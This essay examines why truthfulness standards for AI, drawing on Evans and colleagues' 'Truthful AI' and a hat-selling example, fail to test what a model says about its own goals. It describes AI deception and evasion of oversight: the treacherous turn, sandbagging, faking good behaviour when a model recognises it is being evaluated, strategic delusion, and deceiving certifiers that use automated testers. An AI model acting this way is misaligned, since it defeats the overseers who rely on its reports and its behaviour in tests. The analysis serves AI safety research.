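# Why truthfulness standards for AI reveal little about a model's stated goals

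## Truthfulness, honesty and what an AI says about itself

A truthfulness standard for AI limits how far an AI system's statements may stray from the truth. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early, detailed one. Evaluators compare what a system says with the facts, without asking what the system believed or why it spoke. An outcome-based standard like this suits claims that outsiders can check, such as claims about a product. It is much less suited to what an AI system says about itself, especially about its goals.

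One of the paper's examples is an AI system that sells hats. Suppose it tells a shopper "this hat blocks UV light", "I believe this hat blocks UV light" and "I am trying to help you, not to make a sale".

In the paper's example, a seller claims that its hats block almost all UV light, but they block only UVB, one band of it. Whether the claim is true depends on what the fabric blocks, which anyone with a lamp and a suitable sensor could test without the seller's help.

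"I believe this hat blocks UV light" is true if the AI system selling the hat has that belief, even if the hat is useless. Testing the hat with a UV lamp therefore can't show whether the statement is true. Someone would have to decide what it means for the system to believe something, and then find out whether it does. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could avoid this problem by treating a remark like "I think the sun is bright" as a plain claim about the sun, unless the speaker has clearly ruled that reading out. The seller's statement would then count as a claim about the hat, which the lamp can test.

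Suppose an AI system recommends a hat to a shopper and says, "I am trying to help you, not to make a sale." Whether that is true depends on the system's goal, which the shopper can't infer from the quality of the hat, because a system trying to make a sale would recommend the same hat whenever it suited the buyer. The developer knows more, including what the training rewarded, but that doesn't establish the system's goal either. A system rewarded for sales could have come to pursue something else that happened to produce them.

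### Three definitions

Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. With $S$ standing for any statement, they write:

$$\text{Truthful} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

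$$\text{Undeluded} := \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S))$$

A system that is honest and has only true beliefs is also truthful, because it states only what it believes. But a truthful system is not necessarily honest, since it could logically state only truths without believing any of them. According to the paper, though, a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest in practice.

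Nobody expects a real system to satisfy the truthfulness formula, because it is extremely hard to say many things without ever being wrong. The paper therefore also calls a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods and, above all, avoids negligent ones, which an AI system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. Complete honesty seems more attainable to Evans and colleagues, presumably because a system can say what it believes even when its beliefs are wrong.

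A system with no beliefs that never speaks also meets all three conditions trivially. The definitions limit what a system may say but do not require it to say anything, so a developer has to aim for informative answers separately. The paper compares truthfulness and informativeness to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound system proves only true statements and a complete one proves all of them. This matters for questions about goals, because a system that declines to state its goals has not broken any rule of truthfulness.

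The letter $S$ can stand for any statement, including one that a system makes about itself, such as "my goal is to help you." A truthful system may say this only if its goal really is to help, while an honest system need only believe it, and could be mistaken about itself just as it could about a hat. The definition of truthfulness therefore covers statements about goals, and any difficulty lies in finding out whether the right-hand side of the formula holds.

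### Honest but wrong, truthful by luck

In a call for research on truthful and honest AI, Evans imagines a system that is honest but wrong because it believes the Earth is flat and says so.

Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is a well-known example of the opposite case, in which a speaker tries to deceive but says something true. Fascist guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Anyone who checked Ibbieta's statement against the facts would have to rate it true.

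That sort of luck does not last over thousands of statements, but reward can produce the same result consistently. Evans also describes a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round in order to do better on science quizzes. It would always answer that question correctly, and an examiner would learn nothing from its answers about what it believes. Training can also shape what a model says about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that a model might correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the usual design for such systems) because training taught it to, without inspecting its own workings. A model could likewise learn to say "I only want to help", whatever its aims were, if people rewarded the phrase.

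A false statement can come from a lack of ability or from dishonesty. *Representation Engineering* (2023) notes that the usual tests of truthfulness check only whether the output is correct, so they cannot show which was the cause. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore scores honesty separately from accuracy. Current models can be accurate without always being honest. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), its published account of how it tested the model, reports that the model was more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8 but confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases.

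Writers use "truthful" and "honest" inconsistently. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic asks for a "truthful" model, meaning one that sincerely asserts only what it believes. Evans and colleagues call such a model honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses "truthful" for a statement that the speaker believes. The meaning of "honest" varies even more widely. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) lists definitions that include accurate information, calibrated uncertainty and knowledge of one's own limits. Readers who see a model described as "truthful" therefore have to find out whether the writer was comparing its statements with its beliefs or with the world.

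### What an AI system can report about itself

Evans and colleagues call a system's statements about itself "self-regarding", though the more common term is "self-reports". Examples include an ordinary "I don't know" and any answer to the question "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" Self-reports differ a good deal in how much evidence they give an outsider to inspect.

Of the things an AI says about itself, reports of its past conduct usually have the most evidence to check them against. If an AI selling hats says it compared twelve suppliers before recommending one hat, someone can check its logs, if they were kept. Developers already run checks of this kind. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), Anthropic reports that the model is much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. A grader can catch such an omission by running the code.

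A claim about capabilities can be tested directly by asking the system to do the task. Researchers have studied self-knowledge mostly in this area, and *Don't Ask* (2026) cites findings that models largely know which questions they can answer and partly recognise the ones they cannot. The test can confirm an ability that a system claims, but when a system denies an ability, a poor performance doesn't show whether it lacks the ability or is holding back, which people in the field call sandbagging.

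An intention is a commitment to do a particular thing, and it leaves a record only once the time to do it has come. If a system says "I will send you the fabric's test report tonight", it is easy to check tomorrow whether it did. Evans and colleagues would probably treat breaking that promise as negligent, unless something unexpected had made it much harder to keep. But a missing report doesn't show whether the system meant to send it and failed or never meant to send it.

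A plan is the set of steps by which a system means to reach a goal. The system leaves traces as it carries out those steps, and sometimes it writes an outline beforehand. But a plan can also include steps the system would take only in circumstances that never arise. Suppose the hat seller would have invented a shortage if the shopper had hesitated. The shopper did not hesitate, so the invented shortage appears in no transcript, and a description of the plan that left it out would match everything anyone saw.

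No single event can show whether a model has the goal it states. A goal is an outcome around which a system organises its behaviour across varied situations, so the evidence for it is spread over everything the system does, including what it would do in situations that have not come up. Any finite record of good conduct fits several goals, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests there may be no fact about which of them the system has. Honesty does not solve this problem, because a system can sincerely misreport its own goals. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) counts a self-report as evidence about an inner state only if the report is accurate and is caused by the state it describes.

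### Why overseers want an answer about goals

Asking a model what it values or what it would do is appealing because behaviour tests cannot cover everything a deployed system might meet. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that such tests sample only a small fraction of the relevant settings, and that the gap is widest for long tasks in which a model uses tools or deals with several parties, because those take a lot of work to construct and are hard to measure. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish that its flagship model is reliable across settings.

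The tests have another weakness if the model can tell it is being tested. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, wrote in September 2026 that Astra was remarkably aware of evaluations and might therefore be pretending to behave well to pass them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed an older and more drastic form of this worry in 2014 as the treacherous turn. A system acquires goals that differ from those of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. It recognises the difference, and recognises that the principal would correct it or shut it down if the difference came out. So it behaves as the principal wishes until it can seize power, and then it stops. Until that point it deliberately acts as a loyal system would, so more tests of the same sort only produce more of the same good behaviour.

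In an appendix to their paper, Evans and colleagues propose asking an AI system whether there is any situation in which it would knowingly act in ways that its principal would reject on learning the relevant facts. They reason that a pretender needs the answer in order to pretend. It behaves well now because it expects to behave differently later, so in some sense it must "know" that such situations exist. If it answers "no", it is stating something false that it was in a position to recognise as false, which is an unusually clear violation of truthfulness. The word "knowingly" excludes the blunders that any system might commit.

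A "yes" to this question would not prove bad intent, because a well-meaning system might also have to give that answer, for example if it would refuse to help its principal commit a fraud. Somebody would then have to ask which situations it had in mind, and those answers would have to be true as well. A system could also decline to answer, which truthfulness allows, although Evans and colleagues hope that people would find a refusal suspicious. In their comparison of research aims, truthfulness reduces the risk of a treacherous turn, but only alignment, which gives the system its principal's goals, eliminates it.

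Still, a trustworthy answer would be very valuable because it would cover situations that testers have not built, including those they could not safely build. Evans mentions a similar hope, which he marks as more speculative, that asking an honest or truthful system about hypothetical situations might reveal how it would behave outside the conditions of its training. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that models that could introspect would give people a powerful tool for judging their safety, but that if models cannot introspect, there are basic limits on how far anyone can trust their reports about their own states. In its constitution, Anthropic says that people need to be able to believe what AI systems tell them about themselves as well as about the world, and it requires Claude to have no hidden agendas.

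All of this assumes that the answer is true, and the system with the most to hide has the strongest reason to give a false one. The paper warns that truthful answers here may not be easy to get. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asked the company to verify them. A certifier could use the lamp to verify a statement about the hat, but it is much less clear how to verify a system's statement that it would never knowingly act against its principal. It is therefore unclear whether a standard that checks statements against facts can make that answer trustworthy.

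## The case for judging AI statements by the facts

Evans and colleagues designed their standard mainly to address falsehood on a large scale, rather than statements about goals. One AI system can hold millions of personalised conversations. It can mislead the people who know least about a subject while telling experts the truth, so the people best placed to notice the falsehoods never see them. Evans and colleagues wanted a rule that people could enforce without first working out what an AI system believes.

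Existing law is poorly suited to AI falsehoods because it often requires an intention to deceive, proof of harm, or both. Harm is expensive to trace, and an AI can produce a harmful falsehood without anybody intending it. Suppose a shop trains an AI to sell hats using reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and the reward is a sale. The system tries various sentences, finds that mentioning UV protection sells more hats, and mentions it more often. The owner may never have thought about UV light, and the system may barely understand what would make a claim about UV protection true.

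Evans and colleagues call such a statement a lie anyway. They define an AI lie as a false statement that is strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. A rule that ignores why a system said something can identify these statements without a theory of machine belief.

### Ways around an honesty rule

A rule that AI systems may say only what they believe would also forbid many lies, and Evans and colleagues think it could be a useful part of a wider standard. They object to relying on it alone because a developer or the training process could get around it.

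To call a system dishonest, an evaluator has to show that it believed something other than what it said. A developer could therefore help a system lie with impunity by making it as opaque as possible, perhaps with a design so alien that the word "belief" hardly applied. Training might also produce such a system without anyone intending it, if systems that evaded the honesty check earned more reward. Under an outcome-based standard, the developer gains nothing from opacity, because the evaluator checks the system's statements against the facts and doesn't need to know what it believed.

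An honesty rule is also hard to apply to systems made of many parts. Evans and colleagues compare them to a company whose spokesperson sincerely tells the public something that other staff know to be false. A hat shop could run one AI system that reads suppliers' lab reports, another that writes product descriptions and a third that talks to shoppers and believes the descriptions. If the third makes a false claim about UV protection, there may be no identifiable part that said anything it disbelieved, and so none that broke the honesty rule. The shop can still be responsible under a truthfulness standard, as long as the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

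Even reading a system's beliefs perfectly would not close the loophole that Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system for saying that the hats it sells block all UV light, but penalises it for saying what it does not believe, the system can meet both demands by coming to believe the claim. A developer could deliberately give a system false beliefs that mislead customers but cause the system itself little trouble, or even make it hold a false belief only during a sales conversation. The system would then pass every honesty test, even though customers who relied on its claim would still get sunburnt.

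This last argument is probably the best, because it holds however good the tools for reading beliefs become. The argument from opacity is weaker here, because a certifier could answer it by approving only designs whose beliefs it knew how to read. Evans and colleagues think that approach is promising, though they expect it to be expensive and to deter some developers.

### From a sentence to a verdict

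Suppose the hat blocks UVB but lets through UVA, the other main band of UV in sunlight, and the AI system tells a shopper "this hat blocks UV light". Evans and colleagues gave no numbers for their hat example, so the scores below are only illustrative.

The evaluators first have to decide what the statement claims. A shopper might take it to mean that the hat blocks almost all UV light, or only that it blocks some. Evans and colleagues suggest weighting each reading by how likely a listener is to adopt it, since the standard is meant to protect listeners. If the seller had added that the hat was pure cotton, the evaluators would judge that claim separately, though in the context of the rest. A separate group might interpret the statement, so that all the scorers judge the same claims.

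The evaluators then decide whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false, which Evans and colleagues call establishing ground truth. They give each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1. For a clear claim, the score can be the probability that it is true. For a vague one, such as "it will happen around 2pm", it is a looser measure of how close the claim is to the truth. Evaluators may use everything known about the hat, including the results of tests run after the sale.

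| Reading of "this hat blocks UV light" | Weight | Evaluators' score | Benchmark systems' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blocks almost all UV light | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| It blocks some UV light | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.23 | 0.30 |

The evaluators' total probability that the statement is true is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. If the threshold for claims about sun protection is 0.4, the statement is unacceptably likely to be false. The right threshold would depend on the context and on how confidently the system spoke. Evans and colleagues note that even a statement more than 50% likely to be true could be unacceptable if it suggested far more confidence than was justified.

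This step is much harder for questions on which well-informed people confidently disagree, such as how minimum wages affect unemployment. Evans and colleagues would let evaluators penalise confident answers on either side and accept suitably hedged ones. An AI system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. AI systems might then overload every answer with caveats, although users would find that irritating and would probably choose systems that used fewer.

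A suspected falsehood is negligent only if an AI system could feasibly have recognised it. The simpler test is what other AI systems that do the same job would say in the same position. If almost all other hat-selling systems would say that the hat blocks only UVB, or that they don't know, this one was negligent. But there may be no other hat-selling systems, or they may all have learned to make the same false claim because they had the same sales incentive.

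Evans and colleagues therefore also propose a benchmark, a group of AI systems that evaluators train to predict accuracy scores. These systems only have to score claims about hats, not sell them. A statement counts as a negligent falsehood if the evaluators and the benchmark systems both score it below the threshold. In the table, the benchmark systems have read the supplier's description, which mentions only UVB. Their total of 0.30 is also below the 0.4 threshold, so the seller's claim was negligent. However, people may find it harder to score single statements consistently than to compare one statement with another.

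The result would be different if the supplier had sent a forged lab report showing full UV protection. The benchmark systems would be given the same report and might rate the statement 0.9, so the statement would be false but not negligent. If the shop had forged the report, or had failed to give the system a correct report it had on file, Evans and colleagues would probably hold the shop responsible. They would not excuse a system for being less capable than others, because companies could then avoid blame by deploying systems that seemed too weak to avoid the error.

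Forecasts need a small exception. Suppose the seller says there is a 70% chance that the hat will keep its UV protection through fifty washes, while the evaluators put the chance at 50% and the benchmark systems put it at 80%. The seller's estimate is closer to the evaluators' than the benchmark systems' is, so the seller has not been negligent.

### From one statement to a whole system

Evaluators could judge the seller as a whole by counting its negligent falsehoods per claim, per question or per conversation. Any single measure could be manipulated. For example, a seller judged on falsehoods per claim could improve its record by adding obvious truths, such as that hats are worn on the head. Evans and colleagues suggest combining several measures to make manipulation harder.

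A simple count also treats a slight exaggeration and a flat lie alike if both fall below the threshold. Averaging the accuracy scores would take account of the difference, but a large number of half-truths could still outweigh one clear lie. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could instead measure how false each claim is by

$$(1 - \text{accuracy})^a$$

where a larger value of $a$ gives more weight to severe falsehoods. Imagine two sellers that each make 1,000 claims. Seller A exaggerates slightly in 100 of them, with an accuracy of 0.8 each time, and Seller B makes the UV claim, with its accuracy of 0.23, ten times. Everything else they say is perfectly accurate.

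| $a$ | One slight exaggeration | One UV claim | Seller A's total | Seller B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 20 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.593 | 4 | 5.93 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.457 | 0.8 | 4.57 |

With $a = 1$, Seller A looks more than twice as bad as Seller B, but with $a = 3$, Seller B looks more than five times as bad, because one UV claim then counts for as much as 57 slight exaggerations. Somebody has to decide how much worse a severe falsehood is than a mild one, since the formula doesn't determine the right value of $a$.

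An average can also hide a rare but serious falsehood, so evaluators would look for the worst statements they could provoke. It may be unrealistic to demand that a system never make such statements, because systems like current ones tend to behave erratically on some inputs. Evans and colleagues suggest the weaker requirement that a system never lie to conceal an earlier mistake. An evaluator, or another AI system trained to ask follow-up questions, could ask the hat seller whether the hat blocks UVA and show it a lab result. The seller should then withdraw its claim.

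Certification would apply these tests before deployment. A certifier would need thousands of inputs to estimate the rate of a falsehood that occurs once in every thousand. Nobody could check that many by hand, so the certifier would have to automate at least part of the work. A system that responded differently to automated shoppers might then be truthful during the test and lie to real ones. The certifier would also need some assurance that the system in the shop was the one it had tested. Evans and colleagues knew of no general technical solution to this problem and suggested occasional audits and revoking the certificate of any company that cheated.

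Adjudication deals with statements that people challenge after deployment. One advantage is that it uses real conversations, provided that someone has recorded them. To limit the cost, adjudicators could first run inexpensive software on doubtful statements, then fully investigate only when the software's result was very uncertain or someone was willing to pay. Full investigations might use expert panels or juries. Adjudicators could also search the first few hundred conversations after deployment, with the users' consent, without waiting for complaints. Evans and colleagues propose that sanctions rise sharply with the severity of the falsehood, and that many judgements be provisional so that an early mistake does not permanently stop AI systems from saying something true.

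### What the procedure assumes

The hat is a convenient example because third parties can check a fact about it. For other claims, a log, a contract or a public record could serve as well as a lamp. Without such evidence, evaluators have nothing to compare the statement with, and neither the weights nor the threshold can make up for that.

Evaluators also have to understand the topic at least as well as the AI system they are judging. If they cannot verify a claim, they can either penalise the system and lose the benefit of its knowledge, or accept the claim and let the system lie freely. In 2021 Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost all questions, which is a much less safe assumption in 2026. They suggest that evaluators could eventually use trusted AI systems to judge untrusted ones, or check how developers trained a system instead of checking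 each statement. Both ideas depend on knowing how to train a truthful system. They say it is very unclear whether a system that learned to be truthful where people could check would stay truthful where they could not.

The negligence test also assumes that other AI systems can assess the same claim. Benchmark systems can read a supplier's description as well as the hat seller can. But if a claim rested on information that only the speaker had, the benchmark systems' scores would be little better than guesses and a poor basis for calling the speaker negligent.

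People would also have to trust whoever ran the process. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda. They mention two possible decentralised models, Wikipedia and prediction markets, where people bet on the answers to questions. These might be harder to capture, but prediction markets work best on questions that get a clear answer fairly soon, and many of the most contested questions do not.

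### Adoption by 2026

The United States government requires the AI systems it buys to be truthful. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies to write two principles into their contracts for large language models: ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". The second requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The memo contains no accuracy threshold or negligence test. Agencies rely on vendor documents and user reports, and can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem.

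The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which applies that memo to the department's own purchases, comes closer to certification and adjudication. Solicitations should include minimum accuracy thresholds, though the document sets no figures. Systems must be tested for accuracy before deployment, and contractors must give users a way to report factual errors afterwards. A contractor that fails to correct problems can lose payment or the contract. But contractors warrant only that they used reasonably designed processes to promote factual outputs, so one false answer would not necessarily breach the contract, and the document does not compare a system's answers with what other AI systems would have said.

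The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing programmes for the whole federal government, may adopt a stricter rule. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, the March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their AI systems met the same two principles, while the June draft requires them to ensure it. Some contractors would be responsible for the models of AI companies that may have no contract with the government and may not know that their models are part of a federal project. The clause was still a proposal in August, when the agency received the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

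ISO's *Artificial Intelligence — Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* is a draft standard on how to choose, carry out and interpret evaluations of systems that process language. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German edition, came out in September as a draft European standard. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards association, is taking comments on the draft until 4 November.

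AI developers already measure factual accuracy with benchmarks, in the usual sense of standard sets of test questions or tasks, and as Vought's memo notes, they often publish the scores in model or system cards. Evans and colleagues describe an early collection of hundreds of answers in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, repeated common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They also cite results on a wide range of standardised tests, where GPT-3 answered 44% of questions correctly and its confidence correlated with its accuracy at 0.81. Developers still assess confidence as well as accuracy, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5, and some researchers score honesty separately.

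A certifier could use benchmark scores as a partial measure of average performance, and compare several models on the same questions to estimate roughly which mistakes a competent system would have avoided. It would learn much less about what a system tells its customers, because a system could do very well on a general knowledge benchmark and still falsely tell every shopper that the hats it sells block UV light.

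## Why a claim about goals passes through the standard untested

After the pitch about UV light, a wary shopper might ask the AI system selling the hat whether it has any other aim. Suppose it replies, "I have no aim that I am hiding from you." Evans and colleagues do not apply their procedure to a claim like this, but they describe the steps in enough detail for someone else to do so. The problems that emerge are inferences from their procedure, not their own findings.

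### Running the sentence through the procedure

The evaluators first decide what "I have no aim that I am hiding" claims. Some shoppers would take it to mean that nobody has told the system to push a particular hat, which an adjudicator could check by reading the shop's instructions. Others would take it as a claim about the system itself, which might be working towards something that no instruction mentions. Evans and colleagues read "I think the sun is bright" as a claim about the sun, which evaluators can check without considering the speaker. The same approach doesn't help here, because the system's sentence is about the speaker, and evaluators who ignore the speaker have nothing left to check.

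Suppose the evaluators weight the reading about instructions at 0.3 and the reading about the system at 0.7. They read the instructions, find nothing wrong and score the first reading 1. For the second, they have only a general impression of how often such claims are true, so they score it, say, 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, far above the threshold of 0.4 in the earlier example, so the statement passes. But another seller with the same instructions, the same sales record and a hidden aim would also score 0.93.

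If the evaluators were more suspicious and scored the second reading 0.1, the sum would be 0.37 and both sellers would fail. The result depends on how suspicious the evaluators are of AI systems in general, not on anything about the seller being evaluated.

A general impression can be a good basis for a score. When an AI system forecasts the weather on a particular day next year, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators compare the forecast with the typical weather there. That works because people have recorded the weather for a long time. Nobody has a similar record of how many AI systems had hidden aims, because compiling one would require the test that is missing. The evaluators' 0.9 is therefore closer to a guess than to a base rate.

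They do have some evidence about this particular seller, such as its conduct and its training. Evans and colleagues compare this to how people judge whether a human has lied, by asking whether the person's actions fit their stated beliefs. Such evidence is weak when it comes to aims, because sellers with different aims can recommend the same hats.

The negligence test then brings in other AI systems. Ten hat sellers can give ten opinions about "this hat" because the phrase refers to the same hat whichever system is talking, but "I" refers to a different system each time. If the evaluators ask ten other sellers whether they have hidden aims, each will answer about itself. Nearly all would probably say no, so the first seller's answer would look entirely normal.

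The evaluators could instead ask the other systems, or the benchmark systems, whether the first seller has a hidden aim. Those systems had the supplier's description of the hat, but they would have no such document for the seller's aim and could only guess from the transcript. The information that would settle the question is presumably inside the seller, and giving them a copy of the seller would help only if somebody had tools for reading it.

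The procedure assumes that the evaluators understand the subject at least as well as the model does. When the subject is the model's own goals, the model may have better access to the answer than anyone else, though it could also be wrong about itself.

The negligence test also doesn't cover why a system made a statement. This omission is harmless when the statement is about a hat. But a seller with a hidden aim would deny having one because of that aim, which is what the shopper was asking about. If evaluators had evidence about motives, they could still use it to establish ground truth.

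### Caveats and silence

A cautious developer could train the seller to say, "As far as I can tell, I have no aim that I am hiding from you." This wording is even safer for the developer. Evans and colleagues hold that expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood, since it discourages the listener from relying on the statement.

Joe Collman disputes this in a long reply to their paper, *Truthfulness standards and credibility*. He points out that listeners learn from a system's hedging as well as from what it says. If a system that plainly knows a subject says it has no idea about some question in it, people may conclude that the question is harder than it looks or that the consensus answer is shaky. And if a system is right 80% of the time when it says it has very low confidence, its users will come to hear "very low confidence" as about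 80%. On this view, a hedge can mislead as well as a flat assertion can. That seems right, and it applies to the seller. "As far as I can tell" sounds candid, and some shoppers would probably trust the seller more for saying it.

The standard also allows the seller to say nothing. Evans and colleagues hope that people would find this suspicious, but elsewhere in the paper they recommend refusal to protect private or commercially sensitive information, provided that the system refuses consistently, so that nobody can learn anything from the refusal. The two ideas conflict here because a hat shop has an ordinary commercial reason to keep quiet about which hats earn it the most. If it trained its seller to decline every question about what the seller was trying to achieve, the refusals would be consistent and the shopper would learn nothing from them.

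### Grip

A statement can pass a test because it is true or because the test would have passed it even if it were false. A test's grip is how much its verdict on a statement depends on whether the statement is true. The term and the calculation below do not come from Evans and colleagues, and the numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose that a share $f$ of the claims is false, and that a test flags a share $h$ of the false claims and a share $e$ of the true ones. The chance that a claim is false even though it passed is

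$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{f(1-h)}{f(1-h) + (1-f)(1-e)}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 claims about UV light and 1,000 claims about goals, and 10% of each group are false. A laboratory test flags 95% of the false UV claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the true ones. Evaluators have no evidence for judging the goal claims, so they flag 5% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones.

| | UV claims | Goal claims |
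|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| True claims flagged | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| False claims among those that pass | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| False claims among those flagged | 95 of 140 (68%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

A UV claim has a 10% chance of being false before the laboratory test and about a 0.6% chance once it passes. A goal claim has a 10% chance of being false whether it passes or is flagged, so the test doesn't help distinguish true goal claims from false ones.

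A certifier's accuracy can look good even if it never tests claims about goals. If 90% of those claims were true, a certifier that passed every one would be right 90% of the time and would have learned nothing about any of the systems. If only 1% were false, people could rely on 99% of them with or without the certifier.

Evaluators who cannot verify claims about goals can only penalise them or accept them, and neither option separates the true claims from the false ones. Being stricter doesn't help. Suppose 100 of 1,000 such claims are false. If the evaluators flagged 95% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones, they would pass 45 true claims and 5 false ones, so 10% of those that passed would still be false. Penalising the claims would stop some lies, but only by silencing honest systems along with dishonest ones.

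Having no ability to tell false goal claims from true ones is an extreme case, and indirect evidence would sometimes help. Suppose that some sellers with hidden aims are clumsy, and that by studying sellers' conduct the evaluators flag 20% of the false goal claims and 5% of the true ones. The chance that a passed claim is false would then fall slightly, from 10% to about 8.6%.

Indirect evidence could also be misleading. A seller with something to hide has a reason to keep its record spotless and may be more careful than an honest one. If the evaluators flagged only 2% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, a passed claim would be false slightly more often than an untested one, about 10.3% of the time. Nobody knows whether real systems would behave like this. A system would have to be capable enough to know what the evaluators were looking for, which is more plausible now than in 2021,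 given Transformer's report of how readily GPT-6 Astra recognises evaluations.

### What Evans and colleagues concede

Evans and colleagues were aware of much of this. They write that unless tools for looking inside AI systems become reliable, evaluators could judge a system's statements about itself only by indirect evidence, which would often be insufficient. They think this is acceptable as long as people clearly understand when a system is talking about itself.

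That condition keeps people from mistaking a remark about the speaker for a certified fact about the world, but it helps less if they want to know about the speaker. A shopper who understands that nobody has checked the seller's statement about its own aims still doesn't know whether to believe the statement.

They briefly make a similar exception when discussing governance. They note that physical reality helps keep human lies in check, because some lies are too easy to see through. They expect this to hold for AI systems much as it does for people, except when the systems talk about themselves.

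Their most important concession, made in the appendix, is that getting a system to be truthful about itself may require commensurate progress in transparency, meaning people's ability to understand the mechanisms behind a system's behaviour. They add that truthfulness about other things may require less. Their approach to building truthfulness depends on people's ability to evaluate a system's answers, so when the answers are about the system itself, people may have to be able to evaluate its internal properties for themselves.

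Asking a system about its goals loses much of its appeal if people can trust the answer only once they have tools to check it, because the answer then saves them less work than it seemed to. It might still save some, since confirming an answer is usually easier than finding it. If a system said "I try to sell the hats with the highest margin," investigators would know where to look, but "I have no hidden aim" would give them no particular place to start.

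They also imagine a system that is truthful but opaque. It would be a good source on almost everything except itself, because if people asked how it works, it might not understand its own mechanisms or might refuse to answer. They suggest that such a system could arise if a developer trained a very large neural network to imitate truthful people.

A table in the same appendix compares four properties that researchers want AI systems to have: transparency, explainability, alignment and truthfulness. It marks truthfulness as the only one that evaluates what a system does against the state of the external world, and alignment as the only one that evaluates a system by its internal motivation or goals.

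The definition of truthfulness still covers statements about goals, even though the table may seem to exclude them. The table describes how evaluators would work. For nearly everything a system says, they can check the statement against the world and ignore the system's goals. When the statement is about a goal, they can no longer do that, and checking whether the system is truthful becomes the task that the table assigns to alignment. Applying the standard to such a statement therefore requires a method that the standard was designed to avoid.

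### Asking follow-up questions

Evans and colleagues' main answer to misleading statements that slip past the evaluators is truthfulness amplification. A user who suspects that something is wrong asks the system follow-up questions whose answers can be checked. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion and deception by language models, calls the idea promising and likens it to cross-examination by a skilful evaluator.

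A user could ask the system whether they would change their mind after researching the subject for a day. They could also ask whether the AI Auditors, an imaginary firm that specialises in judging whether AI systems have been misleading, would judge that the system had been misleading in the last three minutes. "Were you misleading me?" is hard to check, but if the firm has a long public record of judgements, a question about its verdict has one clearly truthful answer and one negligently false one.

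This works well for the hat. Suppose the seller says that the hat "offers UV protection", which is true of UVB, and carefully avoids mentioning UVA. The auditors would compare the lab report with what the shopper was likely to think and, judging by their past decisions, would call the claim misleading. The seller must then either admit that the auditors would call it misleading or state a falsehood that everybody can recognise.

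Now suppose the shopper asks whether the auditors would judge "I have no aim that I am hiding from you" to be misleading. This question can be checked because it is about the auditors' judgment rather than the seller's aims. The auditors have the same transcripts, instructions and sales records as any other evaluator. If those contain no sign of a hidden aim, the auditors will not judge the statement misleading, and a seller with a hidden aim can truthfully answer, "No, they would not."

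The shopper could try to fix this by asking what the auditors would say if they knew everything the seller knows. That question addresses the right thing, but nobody can look up the answer, because no actual auditor knows that much and the answer depends on the original hidden fact. People can check only what real auditors say. Giving those auditors better evidence would bring their verdict closer to the ideal one, but asking more questions would not.

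Evans and colleagues also suggest using follow-up questions to catch mistakes. If a system gives wrong medical information one time in ten, and its mistakes on different questions are independent, it will get three related questions wrong only one time in a thousand, so consistent answers are reassuring. But Evans and colleagues specify that the mistakes have to be at least somewhat independent, and false answers about a hidden aim would not be. A seller hiding an aim would have the same reason to answer all three questions falsely, so its consistency would show very little.

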